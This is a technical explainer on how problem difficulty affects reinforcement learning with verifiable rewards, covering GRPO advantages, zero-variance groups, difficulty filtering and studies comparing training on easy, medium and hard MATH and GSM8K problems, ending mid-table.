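# How problem difficulty shapes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and what can be seen inside the network

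## How a model is trained on problems with checkable answers, and what makes a problem hard for it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model to reason. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and training makes the attempts that reached the right answer more likely. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, trace the method's prominence to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Since then, the usual approach has been supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Some experiments skip the fine-tuning. Here, "base model" means the model just before RLVR, whether or not it has been fine-tuned.

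RLVR trains a model on its own attempts, with no reference solution to copy, so how much the model can learn from a problem depends on how often it already solves it. There are no successes to reinforce on problems it never solves and no failures to correct on problems it always solves. Researchers have therefore begun to sort training problems by difficulty and compare the results. Some also track changes inside the network with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which represent its internal activations using a few features from a large learned set.

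### One training step

In one problem from the MATH dataset, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because there are six pairs of two colours and one pair of yellows. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 competition problems like this one in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each reference solution ends with its answer inside a LaTeX "boxed" command, where a program can find it.

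The model receives the problem as a prompt and writes a solution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It samples each token at random from the probabilities it assigns at that point, so repeated attempts differ. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem at one training step form a group, often of eight. Suppose two of the eight rollouts give the answer 7, four give 15 because they treat the yellow marbles as distinguishable, and two give 6 because they omit the yellow pair.

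A program extracts the boxed answer from each rollout and compares it with the stored one. The MATH rules treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, ignore spaces, and accept answers with or without units. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the rollout contains before the box.

The algorithm then compares the rewards within the group, which have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the rollout's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that rollout more or less likely. The advantage is +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a mistaken step in a solution that reached the right answer. The update then changes the network's parameters to make the tokens in the two correct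 rollouts more probable and those in the other six less probable. If all eight rollouts had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero.

In practice, each training step uses many problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which trained models separately on easy, medium and hard problems, used 128 problems per step with eight rollouts each, or 1,024 attempts. Its run on the full MATH training set ended at step 58, after 7,424 problems. This is roughly one pass through the data, so the model got about eight tries at each problem during training.

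### The GRPO objective

The algorithm behind this step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of comparable size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward as the yardstick, which saves much memory and computation. For a problem $q$ and a group of rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$, training maximises

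$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right],\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

where

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

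The network's parameters are $\theta$, and they define the model $\pi_\theta$, which gives a probability for each next token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training problems and sampled groups. $G$ is the group size, and $S_i$ is rollout $i$'s contribution, averaged over its $T_i$ tokens. The $t$-th token of that rollout is $o_{i,t}$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. $R_i$ is the reward of 0 or 1, and $\hat A_i$ is the advantage.

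The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that generated the rollouts. At the first update after sampling, the two versions are identical, so the ratio is 1. If training makes several updates from the same rollouts, the ratio drifts from 1, and the clip function limits how much any token can contribute to the objective. Once a token in a correct rollout is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective. In a wrong rollout, the same applies to making a token less likely once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. DeepSeekMath made only one update per round of sampling, so clipping had no effect. The difficulty study split each batch of 128 into two halves of 64 and updated after each, so clipping can have a small effect there.

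The last term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It discourages the model from drifting away from a fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model at the start of training. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

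with both probabilities taken at that token. This is zero where the two models agree and positive elsewhere. If training has doubled a token's probability, $D_{i,t}$ is about 0.19. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of such a move, and practice varies a lot: *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used 0.001, forty times less. Others omit the penalty altogether, among them *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which does so to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

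DeepSeekMath scored its rollouts with a reward model, a network trained to judge solutions. RLVR as described here uses the checking program instead and keeps the rest of the method the same.

### Difficulty as a success rate

Hendrycks and colleagues label the difficulty of each MATH problem from 1 to 5, following the Art of Problem Solving website. Within each subject, the problems easiest for people are level 1 and the hardest are level 5. The opening problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1.

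The RLVR studies measure difficulty by the success rate, $p$, which is the probability that a rollout of a given model on a given problem earns the reward. They use this measure because an update depends on how well the current model does on the problem. The success rate varies between models and changes during training. In 2021 the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 solved 6.9% of the MATH test problems, after extra mathematical pretraining and fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model of the same size from Alibaba, solves around 65% of a random sample of those problems before any RLVR. In the difficulty study, the success rate on one problem rose from 0.02 to 1.00 when the model trained only on that problem.

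*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) uses both notions of difficulty in a single experiment. Training problems were chosen by human-assigned level, with levels 1 to 4 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and levels 3 to 5 for a 3-billion-parameter model. A problem was then classed as hard if the model's initial success rate on it was below 10%, and as easy otherwise, so a problem the model got wrong six times in seven would count as easy.

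*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* sorts problems into three classes based on eight rollouts from the base model. A problem is easy@8 if all eight are correct, medium@8 if some but not all are, and hard@8 if none are. The appendix defines medium@8 this way, but a formula in the main text requires only that at least one rollout be correct, which would also include easy@8 problems. This inconsistency matters when comparing "medium" training with "easy" training.

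Eight attempts are also a small sample. The chance that a problem with success rate $p$ fails all eight is $(1-p)^8$, and the chance that it passes all eight is $p^8$. The classes therefore blur:

| True success rate | Chance of hard@8 | Chance of medium@8 | Chance of easy@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 57.0% | under 0.1% |
| 43% | 1.1% | 98.8% | 0.1% |
| 81% | under 0.1% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
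| 90% | under 0.1% | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| 99% | under 0.1% | 7.7% | 92.3% |

The study trained models on single problems, ten from each class, and recorded the average reward at the start of each run. One of the ten hard@8 problems started at 0.43, which matches the 43% row. Chance alone could explain why it was classed as hard: out of a thousand problems with that success rate, the model would fail all eight attempts on about eleven. The easy@8 and medium@8 classes overlap heavily, with starting rewards of 0.70 to 0.88 and 0.59 to 0.81 respectively. "Hard@8" is best read as "probably solved rarely". It covers problems the model solves one time in twenty as well as problems it never solves.

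### Counting successes over many attempts

More attempts find more successes, and pass@k puts a number on this: the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct. pass@1 is simply the success rate, averaged over the problems of a test. The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw $k$ rollouts per problem and count the problems with a success among them, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number $n$ of rollouts per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

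$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ rollouts that contain no correct one. With $n=8$, $c=2$ and $k=4$, there are 70 ways to pick four rollouts, and 15 of those contain neither correct one, so the estimate is $1-15/70$, or 0.79. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.25 into $1-(1-p)^4$ gives 0.68, and this shortcut underestimates on average.

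A model can solve many more problems when it gets many attempts at each one. Codex, the programming model in that paper, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, its pass@8 on that problem is 34% and its pass@100 is over 99%.

### The test sets, and what one problem is worth

Studies of RLVR in mathematics mostly report pass@1 on the same few tests.

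- MATH-500 consists of 500 MATH test problems that *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) picked uniformly at random and held out after moving the other 4,500 into its training set; one problem is worth 0.20 percentage points.
- AMC draws on the AMC 12, an American high-school contest. *AlphaOne* (2025) uses 40 problems from 2023, at 2.5 points each, but the scores in the difficulty study move in steps of about 1.2 points, which fits a set of 83.
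- AIME 2024 has the 30 problems of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder round in the same series, and each is worth 3.33 points.
- Minerva contains 272 undergraduate problems in science and mathematics from MIT course materials, worth 0.37 points each.
- OlympiadBench holds 8,476 olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics, of which *AlphaOne* uses the 675 open-ended, text-only mathematics problems in English, worth 0.15 points each.

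A rise on AIME from 10.00 to 13.33 thus means solving four problems instead of three. Papers often average the five scores, and one AIME problem changes that average by 0.67 points, as much as nearly 17 MATH-500 problems.

Even the base model's score is uncertain. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before any further training, scores 11.3 (±3.6) on AIME 2024 and 51.7 on MATH-500. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports 3.33 and 65.00 for the same model. Differences in prompts and sampling settings probably account for much of this gap. But the second paper also gives the same base model 64.00 on MATH-500 in another table. A one-point difference between two trained models is therefore weak evidence unless it recurs across models and tests.

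The models in this research are small and open. The difficulty study used Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, all on eight GPUs, and the unlearnability study by Chen and colleagues used models of 0.5 to 3 billion. Small models make it practical to do the many training runs needed to compare training sets, and looking inside a network requires access to its weights. "Hard" here therefore means hard for a small model. *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (2026) already describes MATH-500 and AMC 2023 as relatively simple, because many large reasoning models score above 80 or 90% on them. If the findings carry over to such models, they would apply to different problems, the ones those models solve at a similar rate.

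Outsiders can't easily check whether they do carry over, because frontier laboratories publish little about the difficulty mix of their own training. Even *DeepSeekMath*, which describes its algorithm in full, reports only that its reinforcement learning used about 144,000 questions related to MATH and to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It does not report how often the model could already solve them.

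## How the success rate sets the size of the training signal

When rewards are only 0 or 1, a group's advantages depend on one thing: how many of its rollouts are correct. Suppose $c$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, so that the observed success rate is $\hat p=c/G$. The average reward is then $\hat p$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}=\frac{\sqrt{c(G-c)}}{G}.$$

A correct rollout's reward lies $1-\hat p$ above the average, and a wrong one's lies $\hat p$ below it. Dividing both distances by $\sigma$ gives the advantages:

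$$\hat A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}.$$

If one rollout in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.38. If seven are correct, the one failure gets −2.65 and each success gets +0.38. With an even split, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. Code that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ instead of $G$ produces slightly smaller numbers, +2.47 and −0.35 in the one-in-eight case.

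### The update from a whole group

An advantage of +2.65 looks like a strong push, but only one rollout receives it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what the whole group adds up to. Let $s_i$ be the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout more likely fastest. At the first update after sampling, and leaving out the KL penalty, the group contributes

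$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i s_i=\sigma\,(\bar s_{+}-\bar s_{-}),$$

where $\bar s_{+}$ is the average of $s_i$ over the correct rollouts and $\bar s_{-}$ the average over the wrong ones. The bracket gives a direction, towards the correct rollouts and away from the wrong ones, and $\sigma$ gives its weight.

With eight rollouts, $\sigma$ is 0.50 for four successes, 0.48 for three, 0.43 for two and 0.33 for one. A group with a single success has about two-thirds the weight of an evenly split group. The weight is zero when there are no successes, so the steepest drop is between one success and none.

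### Groups that give no signal

A group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong is called a zero-variance group, and its advantages are all zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If the model's true success rate on a problem is $p$ and the rollouts are independent, the chance of such a group is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| True success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
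|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 92.2% | 85.1% | 72.4% | 52.4% |
| 5% or 95% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 19.4% |
| 10% or 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| 25% or 75% | 32.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A hard@8 problem with a true success rate of one in twenty gives some training signal in about a third of its groups of eight, while a problem the model never solves gives none at any group size.

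Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, identify the success rate below which most groups have zero reward variance and so give no training signal. As $p$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the chance of a zero-variance group falls steadily from 1 to $2^{1-G}$, so for groups of three or more it crosses one half exactly once. They call this crossing point the majority-degenerate threshold. It is 15.9% for groups of four, 8.3% for eight, 4.2% for sixteen and 2.1% for thirty-two. For large groups it is close to $0.69/G$, so doubling the number of rollouts roughly halves it. The formula is symmetric around $p = 0.5$, so with eight rollouts most groups also have zero variance above 91.7%.

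### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Dr. GRPO, a variant that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, subtracts the average reward but does not divide by $\sigma$. It also drops a length normalisation, which doesn't matter here. The group's update is therefore $\sigma^2(\bar s_{+}-\bar s_{-})$. Averaged over many groups, $\sigma^2$ equals $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$, so the weight on a problem is proportional to $p(1-p)$. GRPO does divide by $\sigma$, so its average weight approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as $G$ grows.

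Both weights peak at $p=0.5$, but GRPO's falls off more slowly, so very easy and very hard problems get relatively more weight than under Dr. GRPO. A problem with a 5% success rate gets 19% of the weight of a 50% problem under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, and 44% under GRPO. The 44% figure assumes very large groups. With eight rollouts per group, two-thirds of the 5% problem's groups produce no training signal, and its relative weight under GRPO drops to 25%.

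Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate, whereas GRPO, in the limit of large groups, maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. A gain of one percentage point on a very hard or very easy problem therefore counts more than twice as much as the same gain on one of middling difficulty. Liu and colleagues regarded this as a bias and removed it. Whether it is a fault depends on how much a trainer values progress on the hardest problems.

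Bay and Yearick estimate the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, each with a success rate measured over 64 attempts by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total weight under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. Problems with success rates between 40% and 60% receive 22.8% under Dr. GRPO and 17.5% under GRPO.

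They then ran a simulation with groups of eight. It contains no language model, only 6,000 "problems" that each have one adjustable parameter setting the success rate, with starting values drawn from Big-Math. Over 150 steps, the extremes received 17.0% of the weight under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO, a much smaller gap than the limit implies. The initially hardest quarter of the problems nevertheless reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Part of that difference could come from step size, because $\sigma$ never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it makes every update at least twice as large at the same learning rate. The simulation also doesn't let progress on one problem help or harm another, which can happen in a network whose problems share parameters.

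### How common silent groups are in practice

In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the logs of an ordinary GRPO run on MATH with eight rollouts per problem. Of 16,882 training steps, 9,922 (58.77%) produced zero-variance groups, where each logged step probably counts as one group. The model generated over 46 million tokens in those groups. The share of zero-variance groups rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. The formula predicts a rise when a model improves on problems it could already often solve, because more of its groups become entirely correct.

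Calculating the share of silent groups from the average success rate can greatly underestimate it. Suppose the model always solves half the problems in a training set and never solves the rest. The average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts that 12.5% of groups of four will be silent, but every group is. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that the real share is always at least as high as the one computed from the mean. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K with groups of four. A mean success rate of 25% would predict 32% silent groups. In one logged run the share was 69%, with 55% of groups all wrong and 14.5% all correct.

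Little learning took place. After 200 steps, test accuracy averaged 28.4% over seven runs, against 25.5% before training. The paper's name for this condition is gradient starvation. (Its baseline carries the label DrGRPO but does divide by the standard deviation, so it counts as GRPO here.)

The same caution applies to Aphale and Liu's own example, a 3-billion-parameter programming model they had fine-tuned for 5.8 passes over its data. During GRPO its pass@1 fell to 2.0%, from which they calculate that 85% of groups carried no gradient. They measured pass@1 on 40 evaluation problems rather than on the training problems, but if the training problems had the same average, the true share would be at least 85%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model with pass@1 between 35% and 41%, they calculate that at most 3.2% of groups carried no gradient, but the true share could be far higher.

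### Sampling larger groups

Sampling more rollouts per problem makes a group more likely to contain both successes and failures, but the compute required grows in proportion. How much the extra rollouts help depends on the problem's difficulty. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem's average update reaches 95% of its large-group value with 11 rollouts at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10%, and 69 at 5%. On Big-Math, the expected share of groups that give no training signal falls from 59% with 4 rollouts to 44% with 8, 32% with 16, and 17% with 64. About 11% of the problems were solved in none or all of their 64 attempts, so even groups of 64 would have given no signal on them.

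When Nie and colleagues doubled the group size from four to eight rollouts, accuracy after 200 steps rose from 28.4% to 81.7%. An increase fits the theory, but the larger groups may not explain all of it, because the runs with eight rollouts also accumulated gradients over more batches and capped rollouts at 192 tokens instead of 256. The untrained model also already solved 81.4% of 200 test questions when it sampled its answers with a limit of 512 tokens. The 25.5% comes from a different procedure, in which the model always takes its most likely token. Training may therefore have taught it mostly to finish within the token limit and to put the answer where the checker reads it.

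Using the same group size for every problem also wastes many rollouts on problems that need fewer. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder problems more rollouts, which raises the chance of sampling a rare correct answer without using large groups for all problems.

### Replacing silent groups

Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, leave the group size alone and refill the batch. Their procedure, dynamic sampling, works as follows:

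1. Sample a batch of problems and generate a group of rollouts for each.
2. Discard every group that is all correct or all wrong.
3. Keep drawing new problems until the batch is full of mixed groups, then update the model.

If 58.77% of groups are silent, as in the MATH run, filling a batch requires sampling about 2.4 times as many groups as it holds. For problems with a success rate of 2% and eight rollouts, the factor is 6.7. *DAPO* still reports little change in total training time. The longest rollouts dominate generation time in a synchronised system, so extra groups increase it less than proportionally. The model also needed fewer steps to reach the same score.

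Adding dynamic sampling raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 42 to 50, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. That is about two and a half more of the 30 problems solved. The team added it last, on top of four other changes to GRPO, so the eight-point gain may not carry over to GRPO without those changes. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to GRPO in a smaller experiment and reported much smaller gains. The average over five mathematics tests rose from 26.3 to 27.3 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 39.6 to 39.9 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

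*Reinforce-Ada* argues that dynamic sampling does nothing for the hardest problems. With a fixed group size, these are the most likely to produce all-wrong groups, which the filter discards, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) enlarges the advantage of correct rollouts on hard problems within DAPO. This strengthens the signal from hard groups that pass the filter but doesn't recover the discarded ones.

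Reusing problems that recently gave mixed groups can avoid the extra sampling. *Prompt replay* (2026) keeps these problems in a buffer, mixes them with new ones, and generates fresh rollouts for both. This sharply reduced the number of zero-variance groups and sped up early learning, but accuracy then levelled off and the baseline caught up.

### Keeping only problems of middling difficulty

Bae and colleagues also tried stricter filters. At each step, the model generates 16 rollouts per problem, and the trainer keeps the problem only if its observed success rate falls within a chosen band. New problems replace the rejected ones until the batch holds 16 problems. Because the success rates come from the current model, the selection changes as the model improves.

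| Band of success rates kept (3-billion-parameter model) | Average over five tests |
|---|---|
| No filter | 26.3 |
| Above 0, below 1 | 27.3 |
| Above 0.1, below 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Above 0.2, below 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Above 0.3, below 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Above 0.4, below 0.6 | 29.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.6 without a filter and 41.8 with the band from 0.3 to 0.7. Choosing problems before training, with a fixed estimate of difficulty, gave the smaller model scores between 26.3 and 28.4.

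One-sided filters did worse than no filter, with averages from 23.8 to 25.9. Removing only the all-wrong groups lowered the average to 24.9, and removing only the all-correct groups lowered it to 24.2, yet removing both raised it. These groups have zero advantage when only correctness is rewarded, so removing them shouldn't change the average this much in either direction. The study also rewarded correct formatting and language, so some of them may have produced a training signal. If they didn't, the results suggest that a difference of a point or two in this average is noise. The rise across successive bands is better evidence than any single comparison.

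Narrow bands reject many groups of rollouts, even for problems of the intended difficulty. With 16 rollouts per group, the band from 0.4 to 0.6 accepts only groups with seven, eight or nine successes, and a problem with a true success rate of 50% produces such a group only 55% of the time. Training with this band passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half the steps, but filling the batches took so many rollouts that total training time could be longer.

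The paper's theoretical argument for the middle is weaker than its experiments. It considers the best model attainable under the KL penalty and measures how far the starting model is from it on a given problem, which comes to

$$D=\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)-\frac{p}{\beta}.$$

The lower bound that Bae and colleagues give for $D$, $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, is largest at a success rate of 50% but does not hold there. At $p=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, $D$ is 0.120 and the bound is 0.125. With $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, $D$ is 11.8 at $p=0.5$ and the bound is 78, and $D$ is largest near a success rate of 4%. The weight $\sigma$ is a better reason to prefer success rates near 50%, because it describes the update that GRPO actually makes.

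### Drawing a signal from unanimous groups

A trainer can also keep the silent groups and compute their advantages differently. Nie and colleagues replace the group average with a fixed reference, so every correct rollout gets +1 and every wrong one gets −1. Training on an all-wrong group then makes all its sampled answers less likely. On average this raises the chance of a success, because some of the probability taken from wrong answers moves to correct ones. The effect vanishes if the model has no chance of producing a correct answer.

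The fixed reference needs no extra rollouts. On GSM8K, it reached 73.8% with groups of four, compared with 28.4% for GRPO, and 85.8% with groups of eight, compared with 81.7% for GRPO. On MATH-500, models trained with groups of eight scored 29.3% with the fixed reference and 32.3% with GRPO. The fixed reference's MATH-500 scores ranged from 21.4% to 43.4% over three runs, so the evidence for it beyond GSM8K is weak.

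*No Prompt Left Behind*, presented at ICLR 2026, introduces RL-ZVP, a method that uses token entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. RL-ZVP makes the sampled tokens more likely in an all-correct group, with the strongest push on high-entropy tokens, and less likely in an all-wrong group, with the weakest push on those tokens. The idea is that high-entropy tokens mark the real choices in a solution. The method needs no extra rollouts or second model because the model already computes the necessary probabilities.

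Evidence that RL-ZVP helps is mostly indirect. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to its own GRPO pipeline and reports that training raised language scores from 25.2 to 29.0 for a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and from 45.3 to 47.5 for a 2-billion-parameter one. Those gains come from the whole pipeline, which also reuses problems from a buffer. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trains only on the silent groups. RL-ZVP averaged 61.3 over seven tests, and the paper's own method, which tries to estimate whether each token is correct, did 3.2% better on average. The paper's explanation is that high entropy marks a decision but doesn't show whether the decision was right. Both papers propose rival methods, so their comparisons deserve some caution.

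None of these remedies supplies a correct solution to a problem the model never solves. That takes outside help, such as a hint.

### The size of an update and its direction

Bay and Yearick call $\sigma$ the size of the learning signal. This is exact in their simulation, where $\bar s_{+}-\bar s_{-}$ always equals 1. In a language model, that difference is a vector with one entry per parameter, and its length varies from group to group, so two problems with the same success rate can produce updates of different sizes.

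The direction of the training signal matters more than its size, and the success rate doesn't determine it. The direction depends on what the correct rollouts shared and the wrong ones lacked, which could be a valid method, a formatting habit or a lucky guess. Yu and colleagues tested how well the sign of the advantage matches the quality of the reasoning. They split a GRPO-trained model's solutions to 500 MATH problems into steps and had another language model judge each step without seeing whether the final answer was right. The judge marked 6.6% of the intermediate steps as wrong in solutions with a correct answer, and GRPO would reinforce those steps. It marked 51.5% of the steps as right in solutions with a wrong answer, and GRPO would discourage those. The judge can err, so the percentages are approximate. But the formula for the advantage uses only the number of correct answers, so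 a lone success in eight gets +2.65 whether it came from a sound derivation or a guess.

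## Training on only easy, only medium or only hard problems

The success rate determines how strongly a problem changes the model, but not what the model learns from it. To find out which problems a model learns most from, researchers train copies of it on different subsets and compare their test scores, but the results conflict. A study of MATH found that models learned almost nothing from the hardest problems, while a study of grade-school arithmetic got its best results by training on the hardest tenth. Another study found that small models did equally well with or without the hard problems. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies define "hard" and in how soon the models could solve those problems once training began.

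### Problems sorted by eight attempts

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* sorted the MATH training problems by the base model's attempts and ran GRPO separately on each set. These are the average scores over AMC, MATH-500, AIME 2024, Minerva and OlympiadBench:

| Training set | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
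| None (base model) | 30.91 | 36.13 | 21.30 |
| Full MATH training set | 37.63 | 46.68 | 20.81 |
| easy@8 | 33.57 | 42.99 | 20.80 |
| medium@2 | 34.32 | 44.44 | 19.38 |
| medium@4 | 34.86 | 44.72 | 19.71 |
| medium@8 | 38.08 | 47.64 | 21.29 |
| hard@2 | 33.25 | 39.18 | 19.40 |
| hard@4 | 32.62 | 37.68 | 20.69 |
| hard@8 | 31.88 | 35.45 | 19.74 |

The number after the @ is the number of attempts used for sorting. A problem that the model first solves on its fifth attempt belongs to hard@2 and hard@4 but to medium@8. As the number rises, the hard sets shrink to the hardest problems and the medium sets grow to include harder ones.

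The clearest result is that both Qwen models did worse on all five tests when trained on hard@8 than when trained on the full set. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.24 points lower and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 5.75 points lower. About a third of the larger model's gap comes from Minerva, where training on the full set raised its score from 11.76 to 30.15 and training on hard@8 left it at 11.76.

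It is less certain whether hard@8 does any harm. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell slightly, from the base model's 36.13 to 35.45, but it solved six more AMC problems and two fewer AIME problems. Those two AIME problems lowered the average by 1.33 points, which is more than the whole decline.

Medium@8 and the full set are best treated as tied. The three models' averages are 0.45, 0.95 and 0.48 points higher after training on medium@8 than on the full set, and a single AIME problem is worth 0.67 points of the average. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved four AIME problems after medium@8 training and three after full training. Without AIME, its average is higher after full training, 44.5 against 44.3. Another table in the same paper lists this model's average after full training as 36.67 instead of 37.63, and its AMC score as 40.96 instead of 50.76. That table may contain errors,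 because it also lists the same five scores for hard@8 as for the base model. The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds.

The meaning of the tie depends on how medium@8 is defined. If it includes problems solved in all eight attempts, as the formula in the main text allows, then medium@8 is the full set without hard@8. The experiment would then show that dropping the hardest problems doesn't hurt performance, but not that medium problems can replace easy ones.

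No training set, including the full set, improved DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct over the base model. Because the model hardly learned from any of the data, its results can't show which part of the data is best.

### How much of the pattern is set size

For the Qwen models, the average score rises from medium@2 to medium@8 and falls from hard@2 to hard@8. The difficulty study attributes the rise to harder problems that the model can still solve. But the medium sets also get larger and the hard sets smaller, so the scores would change in the same way if only the number of different problems mattered. Each run had the same rollout budget, so smaller sets got more passes. The paper does not report the size of each set.

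If the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, succeeds on 65% of its attempts at the training problems, as it does on MATH-500, it can have failed all eight attempts on at most 35% of the problems, or about 2,600. The true number is probably much smaller.

Size alone doesn't explain the scores, though. The study also split the data by the result of a single attempt, into easy@1 (solved) and hard@1 (missed). On the same assumption, hard@1 is about half as large as easy@1, yet the two sets gave similar averages (33.99 and 35.72 for the smaller Qwen model, 41.99 and 42.77 for the larger). The model solves many of the hard@1 problems on other attempts, so they produce mixed groups. Hard@8 has far fewer such problems.

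The model may still be able to solve most hard@8 problems. When the researchers drew 512 attempts per problem, they found 190 MATH problems on which the attempts were either all right or all wrong. If they searched the whole training set, the model can occasionally solve nearly every hard@8 problem, but too rarely for a correct answer to appear often in a group of eight attempts.

### The opposite ranking on grade-school arithmetic

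In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which tenth of a dataset to buy on a limited budget. They sampled five solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K and ranked the problems by success rate. They trained on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth around the median or a random tenth. Every run used 1,000 steps, with one problem per step and eight rollouts per problem.

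The table gives the gain in GSM8K test accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of training steps on which the group had mixed rewards.

| Tenth used for training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | +3.5 (3.7%) | +8.3 (7.8%) | +14.9 (6.6%) |
| Around the median | +26.7 (24.5%) | +24.3 (18.9%) | +28.5 (23.3%) |
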